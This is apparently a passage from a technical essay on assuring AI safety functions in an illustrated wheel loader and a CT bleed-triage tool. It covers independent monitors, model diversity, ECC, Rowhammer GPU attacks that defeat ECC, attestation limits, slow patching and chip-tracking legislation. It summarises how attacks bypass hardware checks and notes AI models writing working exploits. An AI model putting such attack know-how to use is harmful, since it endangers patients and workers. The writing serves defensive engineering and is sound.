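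The drawback is that the monitor also brakes for gravel heaps, walls and parked trucks. At 10 km/h, with a 3-metre zone, drivers could probably tolerate this. At 20 km/h the loader needs 6.8 metres to stop, so in a crowded yard it would brake nearly every time it reversed. To avoid those stops, the monitor would have to distinguish a person from a heap of gravel, which would probably require a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a general difficulty with guards that have to perceive their surroundings. They suggest layers, in which a simpler guard checks each guard that uses some AI, down to one that engineers can assure by conventional methods. A manufacturer that wants 20 km/h therefore has to put more trust in AI, and the simple monitor can't compensate for that.

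Ashmore and Sharp call defining a suitable monitor "non-trivial", which understates the difficulty for the CT tool. A simple program can check that every scan has a score within five minutes, but it can't check whether a scan with a low score contains a bleed, because a program that could do so would itself be a bleed detector. A monitor channel is therefore sufficient only where a simple measurement, such as distance, is enough to prevent the harm.

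### Do diverse models fail independently?

If the only way to check a model is with another model, the assurance case depends on the two making different mistakes. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* with five models of different designs, trained on 18,370 public CT scans. The five models checked an FDA-cleared hemorrhage detector whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see.

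The commercial tool missed the bleed in 532 of 1,315 scans with bleeding. At least one of the five other models detected it in 415 of those scans, and all six missed it in the remaining 117.

The tool found 783 bleeds, of which all five models also found 632 (81%). Five independent models would reach 81% if each missed about 4% of bleeds, but all five would then miss the same bleed only about once in eight million. This calculation wrongly assumes that every bleed is equally hard to find. Most of the scans that the tool and all five models got wrong showed very faint bleeds or, among the false alarms, features that looked like bleeding.

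A second channel is much better at exposing a faulty or compromised computer than at finding bleeds that are hard for any model. If a fault or an attacker made the commercial tool call every scan clear while the five models ran on an unaffected computer, all five would contradict it on at least 81% of the bleeds it previously found.

Checking the tool against five other models also raises false alarms. At least one model disagreed on 697 of the 1,544 scans that the tool had correctly called clear, so the researchers flagged a "clear" result only when all five disagreed. False alarms then affected 1.1% to 1.4% of scans. If a radiologist reviewed the flagged scans, accuracy would improve by 3.4% where 30% of patients had a bleed, but by only 0.41% where 5% did.

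Ashmore and Sharp expected machine learning to make diversity cheaper than it was with separate teams of programmers, because computing time replaces some of the human work. They also thought large test sets would make diversity easier to measure, and Fang and colleagues' counts support this for models. No comparable public measurement seems to exist for different chips. Two makes of chip are unlikely to share a manufacturing defect, but they may share an update server, and two chips from one supplier may also use the same driver and mathematical library. As in the earlier common-cause arithmetic, a few shared failures can outweigh all the random ones.

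The loader's rule of stopping when either channel detects a person would have greater drawbacks in the CT tool. If a scan moved up the queue whenever either channel flagged it, every extra false flag would delay other patients. A third channel could outvote a faulty one, but it would require more hardware.

### What current platforms separate

Texas Instruments' Jacinto 7 chips include a safety island with two processor cores that can run in lockstep, meaning that both execute the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. The company claims SIL 3 for random faults in the island, assuming the buyer also implements the recommended diagnostics and conditions of use.

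Nvidia's IGX Thor, a platform for industrial, medical and robotic equipment, has a safety island with its own processors, memory, power rail and clocks, according to a June 2026 company brief. Nvidia describes the chip as "compatible" with SIL 2 for random hardware failures and the island as compatible with SIL 3. These are a vendor's claims, and "compatible" is weaker than "certified". Nvidia also offers a safety manual, an analysis of failure modes and diagnostics, and an inspection report from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. A loader manufacturer could look in these documents for the accelerator's failure rate, which its assurance case still lacks.

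The platform monitors temperature, voltage, clocks and memory errors, and a regular "heartbeat" signal shows that programs are still running. These checks would detect an overheated chip or a stalled program, but not a chip that seems healthy and falsely reports that the yard is empty. The safety integrity level (SIL) ratings cover random failures, not attacks, and a safety island on the same chip as the AI processor shares its supply chain.

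Nvidia says some IGX Thor versions have only the island, while others add a separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board. A separate microcontroller can still be exposed to tampering from another computer on the board. On the older IGX Orin developer kit, a board management controller that runs Linux can reset the safety microcontroller and replace its firmware, according to Nvidia's *Software Safety Components*. Anyone who relies on the microcontroller therefore has to show who can log in to the board management controller.

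The emergency-stop connections need similar care. Nvidia's *Safety Features* describes two that switch off the AI computer, which doesn't by itself stop a machine. Switching it off would stop the illustrated loader, because the brakes come on when the vision computer stops transmitting.

Nvidia's *Safety MCU*, also about IGX Orin, presents AI mainly as an early warning. In its example factory, a robot arm has its own sensors and emergency stop, while the AI platform monitors the area from above and sounds an alarm before anyone gets too close. Protection at the machine needs the strictest certification and costs the most, partly because stopping the arm halts the production line, and the AI is meant to make such stops rarer. But a conveyor belt in the same factory has no safety device of its own and relies on the platform to stop it, so the separation inside the platform must provide all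 the protection that the arm gets from its own emergency stop.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The part of its successor that contains worked examples was still a draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026.

### Checks inside the computation

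ECC, checksums and similar checks need the fewest extra resources of any protection, but they require the most trust in the AI computer. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slows AI models by up to 10% on Nvidia's A6000 card, with a medical imaging model slowed the most. According to their later work on GPUThor, ECC also takes up 6.25% of the memory (3 GB on a 48 GB card), because the card appears to store two bytes of check data for every 32 bytes of data.

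The delay from ECC is too small to justify leaving it out of either example system. If ECC raised the loader's processing time from 200 to 220 milliseconds, the loader would travel less than 6 centimetres further at 10 km/h. The CT tool, which has a five-minute limit for scoring a scan, would take at most half a minute longer.

*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents software checks for embedded chips, which often lack ECC. While the chip computes one layer of the model, the software copies the previous layer's weights back to the main processor and compares them with the originals. It also checks whether results are within their possible range. For example, an output that must be between 0 and 1 can't have a minus sign. Where a flipped bit could cause a harmful error but leave the result within its range, the main processor repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the model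 restarts from the faulty layer.

The tested models kept their accuracy despite about 4,000 flipped bits and ran less than 9% slower, whereas running everything three times and taking a vote would triple the computation. But the method assumes that the main processor's memory and the graphics chip's registers and cache are free of errors. GPUBreach and GPUThor gave an attacker control of the main processor, and therefore control of the originals and the comparison.

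Test inputs with known answers can reveal faults that leave the weights intact. The loader processes ten images per second, and one of these could be a stored image of a person. A fault that hides every person would then show up within about a second. A fault that corrupts only one image in 100, at random, would take about 300 test images, or five minutes, to detect with a 95% chance. An attacker could program the computer to recognise the test images and answer them correctly, so a separate controller should choose the images unpredictably and check the answers.

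Plausibility limits use what engineers know about the world outside the chip. A person who was 5 metres behind the loader in one image can't be gone a tenth of a second later, so the system requires several images with no one there before it releases the brakes. The rule doesn't help if the model never detected the person.

Such checks can only find the kinds of error their designers thought of. The Therac-25 also ran a periodic checksum, but a checksum detects changes in stored data, so it could not detect programming mistakes that had been there from the start.

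### The two examples redrawn

With independent protection, the AI computer in each example has less authority.

| | Wheel loader (illustration) | CT tool (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI computer may | Request braking while the loader reverses | Flag a scan as urgent |
| It has no means to | Release the brakes, raise the speed limit or alter the monitor | Remove a scan, change the images or alter the waiting limit |
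| Independent protection | A 10 km/h limiter, and a radar monitor that brakes at 3 metres | A reading list on another computer with a one-hour limit, and a radiologist who reads every scan |
| Claim that survives full compromise | On dry, level ground, the reversing loader stops before it hits a person standing behind it | No scan waits more than about an hour longer than it would without the tool |
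| Benefit that is lost | Earlier braking for people up to 8 metres away | Faster reading of scans with bleeding |

The CT claim holds whichever scans the server flags, because once a scan is an hour old, the list puts only older scans ahead of it, and those would have come first in an ordinary queue anyway. The scan may also have to wait while the radiologist finishes the one already on the screen. The one-hour rule protects patients with other urgent conditions too. They need this protection most in hospitals that rank their triage tools by urgency, where a compromised tool at the top of the ranking could otherwise push its false alarms ahead of everyone. Mastrianni and colleagues found that such ranking usually saves the top-ranked patients more time and delays the others more.

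The claim covers only delay. To keep the server from influencing the diagnosis, the reading list should hide the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded a finding. If the AI reports exams without a human reader, no useful claim holds once the server is fully compromised. The manufacturer would then have to add a second reader or accept that the assurance case depends on the hardware.

The loader's case can now include an independent channel, which makes its open entry for arithmetic less important. The estimated rate of undetected dangerous errors was 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, against a limit of 10⁻⁷. Using an invented figure for illustration, suppose the monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it needs to brake. An undetected dangerous error and a monitor failure would then coincide about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, roughly a hundredth of the limit, before counting causes that could make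 both fail.

That calculation applies to accidents. If someone has taken over the vision computer, only the monitor and the driver can still prevent a collision. Suppose a person stands in each loader's path ten times a year and the driver never notices. One compromised loader would hit somebody about once in a century. If a malicious update reached 1,000 loaders, they would hit about ten people a year. In a fleet of that size, the monitor gives the manufacturer only a little time to find the compromise.

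## Checking the hardware in service and responding when a flaw is disclosed

A manufacturer can find a compromised vision computer in its fleet only if it knows what each loader should contain and can compare that with what it does contain. The assurance case describes the platform as it was on the day of the assessment. By the loader's third year, a mechanic may have replaced a circuit board, the chip supplier will have issued new firmware, and the memory will have aged. The case therefore needs new evidence from machines in service about their parts, their software and whether they still calculate correctly.

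### Knowing which parts are installed

Provenance is the record of where a part came from and who has handled it since. For the loader's circuit board, it would include the distributor, the delivery batch, the serial number and the workshop that fitted any replacement. A dishonest seller can forge paperwork, so some chips have a cryptographic identity. The chip maker stores a secret key in the chip during production and signs a certificate for it. Anyone can check the chip by sending it a random number, because only a chip with that key can return a valid signature.

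This identifies only the chip that holds the key. Memory seldom holds a key, and a seller can rewrite the small record that describes a memory module. This is a problem for Rowhammer, which depends on the memory. OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools research computers, summarises Nvidia's advice that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform, its design and its settings. An entry such as "RTX A6000" is therefore too coarse for a component list, which should also give the type and maker of the memory. The software bill of materials that US law requires for medical devices doesn't cover these details. CISA published a format for hardware lists in 2023, but its use is voluntary.

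### One start of the loader

Secure boot is a chain of checks in which each program verifies the next one before running it. Attestation adds a signed report of what ran. In the illustrated loader, a start could go like this:

1. The driver turns the key, and the processor runs a short program that the chip maker built into it permanently. This is the root of trust. Nothing checks it, and every later step relies on it.
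2. The root program loads the start-up firmware and checks the loader manufacturer's digital signature. If the signature is wrong, the computer doesn't start.
3. The root program also calculates the firmware's hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes, and adds it to a protected register.
4. The firmware does the same for the operating system, which then does it for the detection software and the weights. They also record settings, such as whether ECC is on and the debug port is closed.
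5. The controller of the radar monitor sends the vision computer a new random number.
6. A security circuit signs the random number and the register's value with a key that never leaves the circuit.
7. The controller checks the signature and the random number, and compares the value with a list of approved ones. It unlocks reverse only if everything matches.

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, because the circuit always calculates:

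new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

If somebody alters the firmware, the hash of the altered firmware goes into the register before that firmware runs, so every later register value differs from the expected one. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an earlier valid report.

The signature check and the approved list catch different problems. Last year's firmware still has a valid signature, so it would start normally even if it contained a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. But its hash is no longer on the list, so reverse would stay locked. The loader keeps the list on board because a quarry may have no network. The CT tool's server can report to the manufacturer over the internet, but if it is a virtual server, the report may describe only the virtual machine unless the cloud provider also passes on a report from the physical machine.

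### What a valid report leaves open

The hashes are computed from files and settings. A computer with a faulty multiplier or a hardware trojan in its accelerator loads the same files as a healthy one and produces the same register value. Attestation therefore supports the assumption about firmware and configuration but not the one about arithmetic.

The report also describes the software only as it was when loaded. In the GPUBreach attack, researchers changed an instruction in graphics memory after the software had started. The register would still have held the hash of the unaltered file, no matter how often the controller requested it.

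Approved firmware can be unsafe from the start. The function that let outsiders overwrite the Contec patient monitor was in the firmware Contec delivered, so attestation would have confirmed it as genuine. Genuine firmware can also do things its maker didn't intend. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows* describes a hobbyists' tool that gets Nvidia's properly signed boot firmware to unlock two speed settings on consumer cards, which speeds up arithmetic until the power goes off. The tool works only if the computer's secure boot is off or its owner has set it to trust the tool's file, so it doesn't break attestation. But checking only the signature on Nvidia's firmware would have revealed nothing wrong.

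In October 2025, several academic teams published attacks that used inexpensive equipment connected between a server's processor and its memory. In one of them, TEE.fail, researchers extracted the keys that server processors use to sign attestation reports, and could then sign false reports that passed the usual checks. They showed that this also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs in such servers. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections.

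An intruder on a hospital's network can't attach equipment to a memory module, but a cloud provider's technician could, and so could a repair shop that has the loader for hours. The value of a signed report therefore depends partly on who has had unsupervised access to the hardware. The GPU attacks of 2026 don't need physical access, because they act after the hardware has passed the check.

### Error counts and self-tests

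Error telemetry is a running record of corrected errors, uncorrectable errors, resets and temperatures. On the RTX A6000, the workstation card used in most of the GPU attacks, ECC repairs a single flipped bit and adds one to a counter. Lin and colleagues attacked that card with ECC off and found about 14,300 flips in each section of its memory. Each section took 24 hours, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), so there were about ten flips a minute. If ECC corrected them at a similar pace, an alarm set at 20 corrected errors an hour would go off within minutes.

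The hospital would probably have more time than that. The attacker first has to find the weak cells on the hospital's own card, which took the researchers about four days, and the search causes corrected errors. The hospital loses this advantage if the attacker already found the weak cells while renting the same card from a cloud provider.

The counters miss some errors. Lin and colleagues report that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops. At ten errors a minute, that would take several hours. The card replaces a row of memory only after it detects an error, so the record of replacements omits silent errors. Worse, the card logged the silent triple flip, the most dangerous error, as corrected.

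An assurance case that cites ECC also needs evidence that ECC is on in each machine. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, administrators can check this on older cards through the main processor or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer. The management controller gives better evidence, because an intruder who controls the main processor could fake the result of a check made through it. Some newer cards have ECC inside the memory chips and turn it on automatically, but Lin and colleagues note that this makes errors less visible from outside.

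Only a test with known answers can reveal faulty arithmetic, which memory counters do not detect. The loader's short test at each service can miss an intermittent fault that only hours of testing would expose. A loader stands idle most nights, so it could run a long test once a month on external power. A hospital's CT server is never idle for that long, so a second server would need to take over during the test. In either case, a separate computer should check the answers, as with the test images during operation.

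### How the advice on ECC changed

In July 2025 Nvidia confirmed GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a graphics card, and told customers that ECC could prevent it, as SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against Nvidia GPU* reported. Nvidia's notice cited the researchers' tests. Anyone who then wrote "ECC is on, so Rowhammer can't change the weights" in an assurance case had support from both Nvidia and the researchers who discovered the attack.

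The same University of Toronto team reported GPUBreach to Nvidia on 11 November 2025, according to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*. When the attack became public in April 2026, Nvidia said only that it might update its notice. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* warned that ECC was unreliable against several simultaneous bit flips. The warning was an undercutting defeater (a reason for doubt) because no GPU attack had yet beaten ECC.

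On 29 April the team privately told Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business that its GPUThor attack could defeat ECC. Nvidia asked the team to keep this confidential until 25 August and published its new notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. For 114 days, public advice still supported the claim that ECC protected against Rowhammer, although it was false for the A6000. Such embargoes are normal and give vendors time to prepare, but hospitals and medical manufacturers had no way of knowing about the flaw. An assurance case can remain valid during an embargo only if no important claim depends on a single layer of protection.

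According to OSG's summary of the new notice, ECC is not a complete mitigation by itself, and a driver update won't fully solve the problem. Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring error counts and reviewing who shares each GPU. There was still no patch or CVE number (the identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) when TechRadar covered the attack in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. Many hospitals find flaws with automated scans that match their equipment against that catalogue, and these scans can't flag a flaw that has no entry.

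The paper says only that the attack code "will be available", but the team scheduled its release for 15 November, the first day of the conference in The Hague that accepted the paper. That date has passed, so a hospital should assume that attackers have the code, even if it hasn't confirmed the release.

What happens to a case that cited ECC depends on the hardware:

| Hardware | Result of the GPUThor tests | The claim that ECC stops Rowhammer |
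|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Control of the host with ECC on | False |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | At least 72,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off; no test with ECC on | No longer supported |
| A10, A30, newer Ada cards | No flips in the one gigabyte tested | Not disproved, on thin evidence |
| Embedded chips with low-power memory | Not tested | Never had this support |

A manufacturer should read the paper or the vendor's notice before changing its assurance case. The Next Web reports that the attack took over the host on all four workstation cards with ECC on, and a manufacturer that relied on that report would put three of the cards in the wrong row.

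On every card, ECC still corrects single bit flips from neutrons as well as it did before, so the calculation of accidental errors doesn't change. An assurance case that includes the claim "ECC protects the weights" has to split it into a claim about accidents, which still holds, and a claim about attackers, which needs new support.

### Continue, restrict or withdraw

A manufacturer that receives such a notice can work through the questions below in order. The inquiry ends if the part isn't present. Both systems are the illustrated ones, and their designs now include the independent protection.

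| Question | Wheel loader | CT tool on its own A6000 server | CT tool on a shared A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the part present? | No, but a related embedded chip is | Yes | Yes |
| Can an attacker meet the conditions? | Only by getting a program past the signature check | With an account on the server | Yes, any company on the card can |
| Which claims depend on it? | Weights, firmware and configuration | The same | The same |
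| Does another layer hold? | Speed limiter and radar monitor | One-hour waiting limit and radiologist | The same |
| Decision | Continue; allow no outside apps | Continue with restrictions | Move to an unshared card, or switch off until then |

When a flaw is disclosed, it is often unclear at first whether the hardware in service is affected. OSG's inventory had included two GPU models with the same class of memory as the vulnerable cards, but Nvidia had not confirmed that either was vulnerable. The loader manufacturer is in a similar position. Nvidia's notice also gives guidance for embedded chips, but the researchers didn't test any, so the manufacturer should ask its supplier and assume that the chip is vulnerable until it gets an answer.

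An assessment of what attackers can do can change within weeks. GPUThor requires someone to run an ordinary program on the GPU, which on a dedicated server used to require stealing a password. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw, present in Linux since version 4.4, that an attacker can trigger over the network without logging in. Anthropic's Claude wrote a working attack that takes full control of some servers. In a separate project in October, an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working methods for turning an ordinary Linux account into full control, at about $1,280 each. An intruder with one of those methods doesn't need Rowhammer. Keeping Linux up to date may therefore now matter more for the CT server than replacing the graphics card, and an assessor who called the conditions "difficult" in August should reassess them.

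Restrictions on the dedicated server would include removing unnecessary accounts, turning on the IOMMU and setting an alarm on the error counter. Nvidia expects a properly configured IOMMU to block or substantially limit the route to the host. The experiments partly support this. Of the 27 errors on the A6000 that Lin and colleagues found suitable for an attack, only the silent one could be used with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU therefore prevents attacks using most of these errors, but it does not restore the original claim.

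Withdrawal has a cost that the hospital can estimate. In the earlier queue example, patients with bleeding waited 13 minutes on average with a working tool and 40 without it, so switching off costs each of them 27 minutes. With the waiting limit, a fully compromised tool makes a patient wait at most about an hour longer than no tool would. If q is the probability that the server is compromised, leaving the tool on gives the shorter average wait as long as:

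27 × (1 − q) > 60 × q

This holds while q is below about 31%. For a published flaw on a dedicated server with no sign of an intruder, q is surely well below that, so the hospital should keep the tool running. Evidence of an intrusion changes the answer, because q rises and because the formula leaves out the danger to other systems. The formula also treats every minute of waiting as equally harmful, which is untrue for a patient with a large bleed.

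The hospital can't tell who else is running programs on the shared card, so it has much less reason to think q is low. It is better to move the tool to an unshared card, and phone calls from emergency doctors can serve as a safeguard until then. A tool that reports exams without a human reader has no other safeguard on any vulnerable card, so its manufacturer should bring in human readers at once or withdraw it.

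Withdrawing the loader could mean locking reverse on every machine until the supplier answers, but a building contractor won't stop work for that. The contractor will probably rent an older loader with no person detection, which is more dangerous than one that has a theoretical weakness but still has a limiter and a radar. Locking reverse makes sense for a single machine that has failed its attestation check, because the failure is evidence about that particular machine.

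### How slowly fixes arrive

A fix for the Linux flaw has to pass through several organisations. The developers of Linux corrected the flaw in mid-October 2026, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which supply much of the world's server software, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Once they release a corrected version, the maker of the CT tool has to test it with the tool, and the hospital has to find time to install it.

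Hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to Hodson (2026) in an article on a Siemens Healthineers research project. The article credits the figure to *Operation Patchlight*, from the think tank IFP, rather than to Siemens. It doesn't explain which devices the figure covers or whether the count starts when the flaw is published or when the update is released. The figure is good enough to show that the delay is more than a few weeks, but an assurance case shouldn't use it as a measured rate. A delay of 491 days from Nvidia's notice of 21 August 2026 would end on 25 December 2027, more than 13 months after the planned release of the attack code.

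Hodson attributes the delays to security teams that lack the staff to install every update and clinicians who postpone updates that might disrupt their work. Hospitals may also have to take major imaging equipment out of use while they fix it. For GPUThor, turning on the IOMMU requires a restart, but a lasting fix requires replacing the card. The manufacturer would then have to repeat the comparison on its 200 reference scans, since the new card may produce different outputs.

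Some equipment will never get a fix. In March 2026, RunSafe, which sells device security software, surveyed 551 people involved in buying medical equipment. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* reports that nearly 30% said they were using devices the maker no longer supported, and that 44% were running unsupported devices with known, unpatched flaws. The second figure can't be a share of all respondents, because it is larger than the first. If it means 44% of those with unsupported devices, it comes to about 13% of all respondents. RunSafe has an interest in alarming figures, but the survey also found buyers becoming stricter, with 56% having rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025.

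No comparable survey seems to exist for construction or mining machines, which can work for 20 years. A loader built in 2006 predates the first Rowhammer demonstration by eight years. The A6000 went on sale at the end of 2020, and its ECC was defeated less than six years later. The Linux flaw had been in the code for more than ten years.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, will require makers of connected products to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, and for longer if the product can be expected to stay in use longer. A manufacturer would struggle to justify only five years of support for a loader that lasts 20. But when setting the support period, the manufacturer may also consider how long its suppliers support the core components, and few suppliers of AI chips promise 20 years.

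The manufacturer can put the vision computer in a module that a workshop can replace, and repeat the reference test with each new generation of chip. It should also decide before the first sale what happens when support ends. At that point, the illustrated loader could switch off its AI detection, keep the radar monitor and reverse at no more than 5 km/h. Working more slowly would give the owner a reason to pay for a new module.

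## Remote disabling and tracking features in chips

Some US politicians and researchers want advanced chips to have built-in controls, which could add another way for a chip with no fault to stop working. The US government has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Some proposed controls would only report a chip's location, while others would let a government or manufacturer disable it remotely. The difference matters a great deal for an assurance case, because a chip that only reports its location can keep detecting people or processing scans.

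### Locating a chip and stopping it

The most popular way to locate a chip is to time a signal. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, and so can't make a distant chip appear nearby.

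An honest owner can still fail the check. If a congested network adds 10 milliseconds, the limit on the chip's possible distance rises from 150 to 1,650 kilometres, and the chip could be in another country. A failed check that leads to a phone call or an inspection does no harm to patients. If a failed check switched the chip off, a slow connection could shut down a hospital server that had never moved.

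The signature is also vulnerable because someone with physical access might extract the chip's secret key, according to Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then put the key in a computer near the landmark server and use the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead, which worked in small tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining signal checks with a small number of physical inspections.

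Disabling a chip remotely also requires a part of the chip or its firmware that can stop it from working. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips be required to have a licence to operate and to verify it before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Geofencing, a related idea, limits a chip's behaviour inside and outside set boundaries, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses limits on how many AI accelerators someone can link together, though such a limit would hardly affect a loader with one accelerator.

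### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns chip location. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

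The negotiators had not released their final text by then, though Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal. Representative Bill Huizenga's version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a signal check, a periodic inspection, a statement by a trusted company that it still controls the chips, or another method the department accepts. The text covers certain classes of chip that export rules already control, and only those designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and anything inside the United States.

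| Hardware | Would Huizenga's text cover it? |
|---|---|
| Embedded AI chip in the illustrated loader | No, because it isn't a data-centre product |
| GPU built into a CT scanner | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Data-centre GPU running the illustrated CT tool outside the US | Yes, if it belongs to a controlled class |
| The same GPU in a US hospital | No |

Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act provides only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, overstates this protection by claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The text leaves the department's other export powers untouched, so a later rule under those powers might still try to require one. The text does direct the department to study whether stronger mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities,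 and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk.

Some supporters of chip tracking consider the Act too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act passes. The March version required companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering, but Huizenga's June text only allows the department to demand those reports.

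Three related bills cover sales and access, and none would require a kill switch in chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act targets chipmaking machines, and the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November the department also announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore. Hospitals in those countries could find it harder to replace a faulty or vulnerable GPU unless they get an exemption.

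### Nvidia's objection and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator referred to American calls for tracking features, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. According to the stock-news site Parameter, after security reviews, Chinese officials later stopped domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware.

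Nvidia published its general objection, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August. The company points out that its GPUs are in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems. It calls a built-in kill switch a "permanent flaw" that the user can't control and hackers would exploit. As a precedent, it cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious weaknesses in that chip. Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls.

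Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist controls. It earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026, and customers abroad may avoid a chip that the US government could turn off. Its trade association called tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, while Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for that conversation.

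Nvidia has since moved closer to the supporters. In December 2025 it presented location software for data centres. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the software had no kill switch. The software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when Nvidia defended it in 2025, but on 30 November 2026 the company made it compulsory for some cloud providers outside the US. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

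This doesn't weaken the technical argument about kill switches, but a hospital can't confirm from a company's blog that its scanner has no kill switch. Attestation wouldn't confirm it either, because genuine firmware could contain the switch.

### What supporters propose

The supporters' papers mostly defend location checks, so they don't address Nvidia's point about scanners that stop working. The think tank CNAS (2025) wants software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that a software-only approach is feasible and relatively cheap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the software could locate a chip to within about 50 miles, couldn't read the chip's data, and would let the chip keep working after a move. Sites with no internet connection could use inspections instead.

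Supporters of location checks can have commercial interests too. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues for the checks, and GeoComply sells location technology.

A location check also avoids the master-key problem, because each chip signs with its own key and no key can shut a chip down. Someone who stole the manufacturer's certificate key could forge chip identities, which would undermine export control but would not let them switch off a scanner.

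A disabling system needs somebody who can authorise chips, but it could divide that power among several bodies. Suppose a chip obeyed an order only if three of five independent bodies had signed it. If thieves had a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the thefts were independent, they would steal three or more keys in the same year about once in 100,000 years. But a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures would let an attacker bypass all five bodies, and independent bodies might still agree on a wrongful order.

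### Four defeaters

A disabling feature adds a component that can fail in a new way. In an assurance case, the feature could defeat a claim that the system stays available, and sometimes a claim that it is safe.

A remote disabling feature can shut down a chip by mistake, without any attack. A hospital might buy a used server whose licence is still in the previous owner's name, or a clerk might enter the wrong serial number. If 10,000 hospital chips renewed their licences every day and the system wrongly refused one renewal in a million, three or four chips a year would stop working.

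If 10,000 scanners contained chips with the same remote disabling feature, an attacker who gained control of it could stop them all at once. Hospitals normally deal with a broken scanner by sending patients to a nearby hospital, but this works only if that hospital's scanner is running. A hospital can therefore learn little about this risk from the probability that a single scanner will fail.

A chip can stop working if it loses contact with its licensing server, even when nobody means to disable it. Suppose a licence lasts 24 hours and the chip renews it every 12. When the network fails, each chip has between 12 and 24 hours left, so an 18-hour outage would stop about half of them. With a 30-day licence renewed daily, an outage would have to last at least 29 days to stop any. The short licence would be especially problematic during a ransomware attack, when a hospital may disconnect from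 the internet to protect its other systems.

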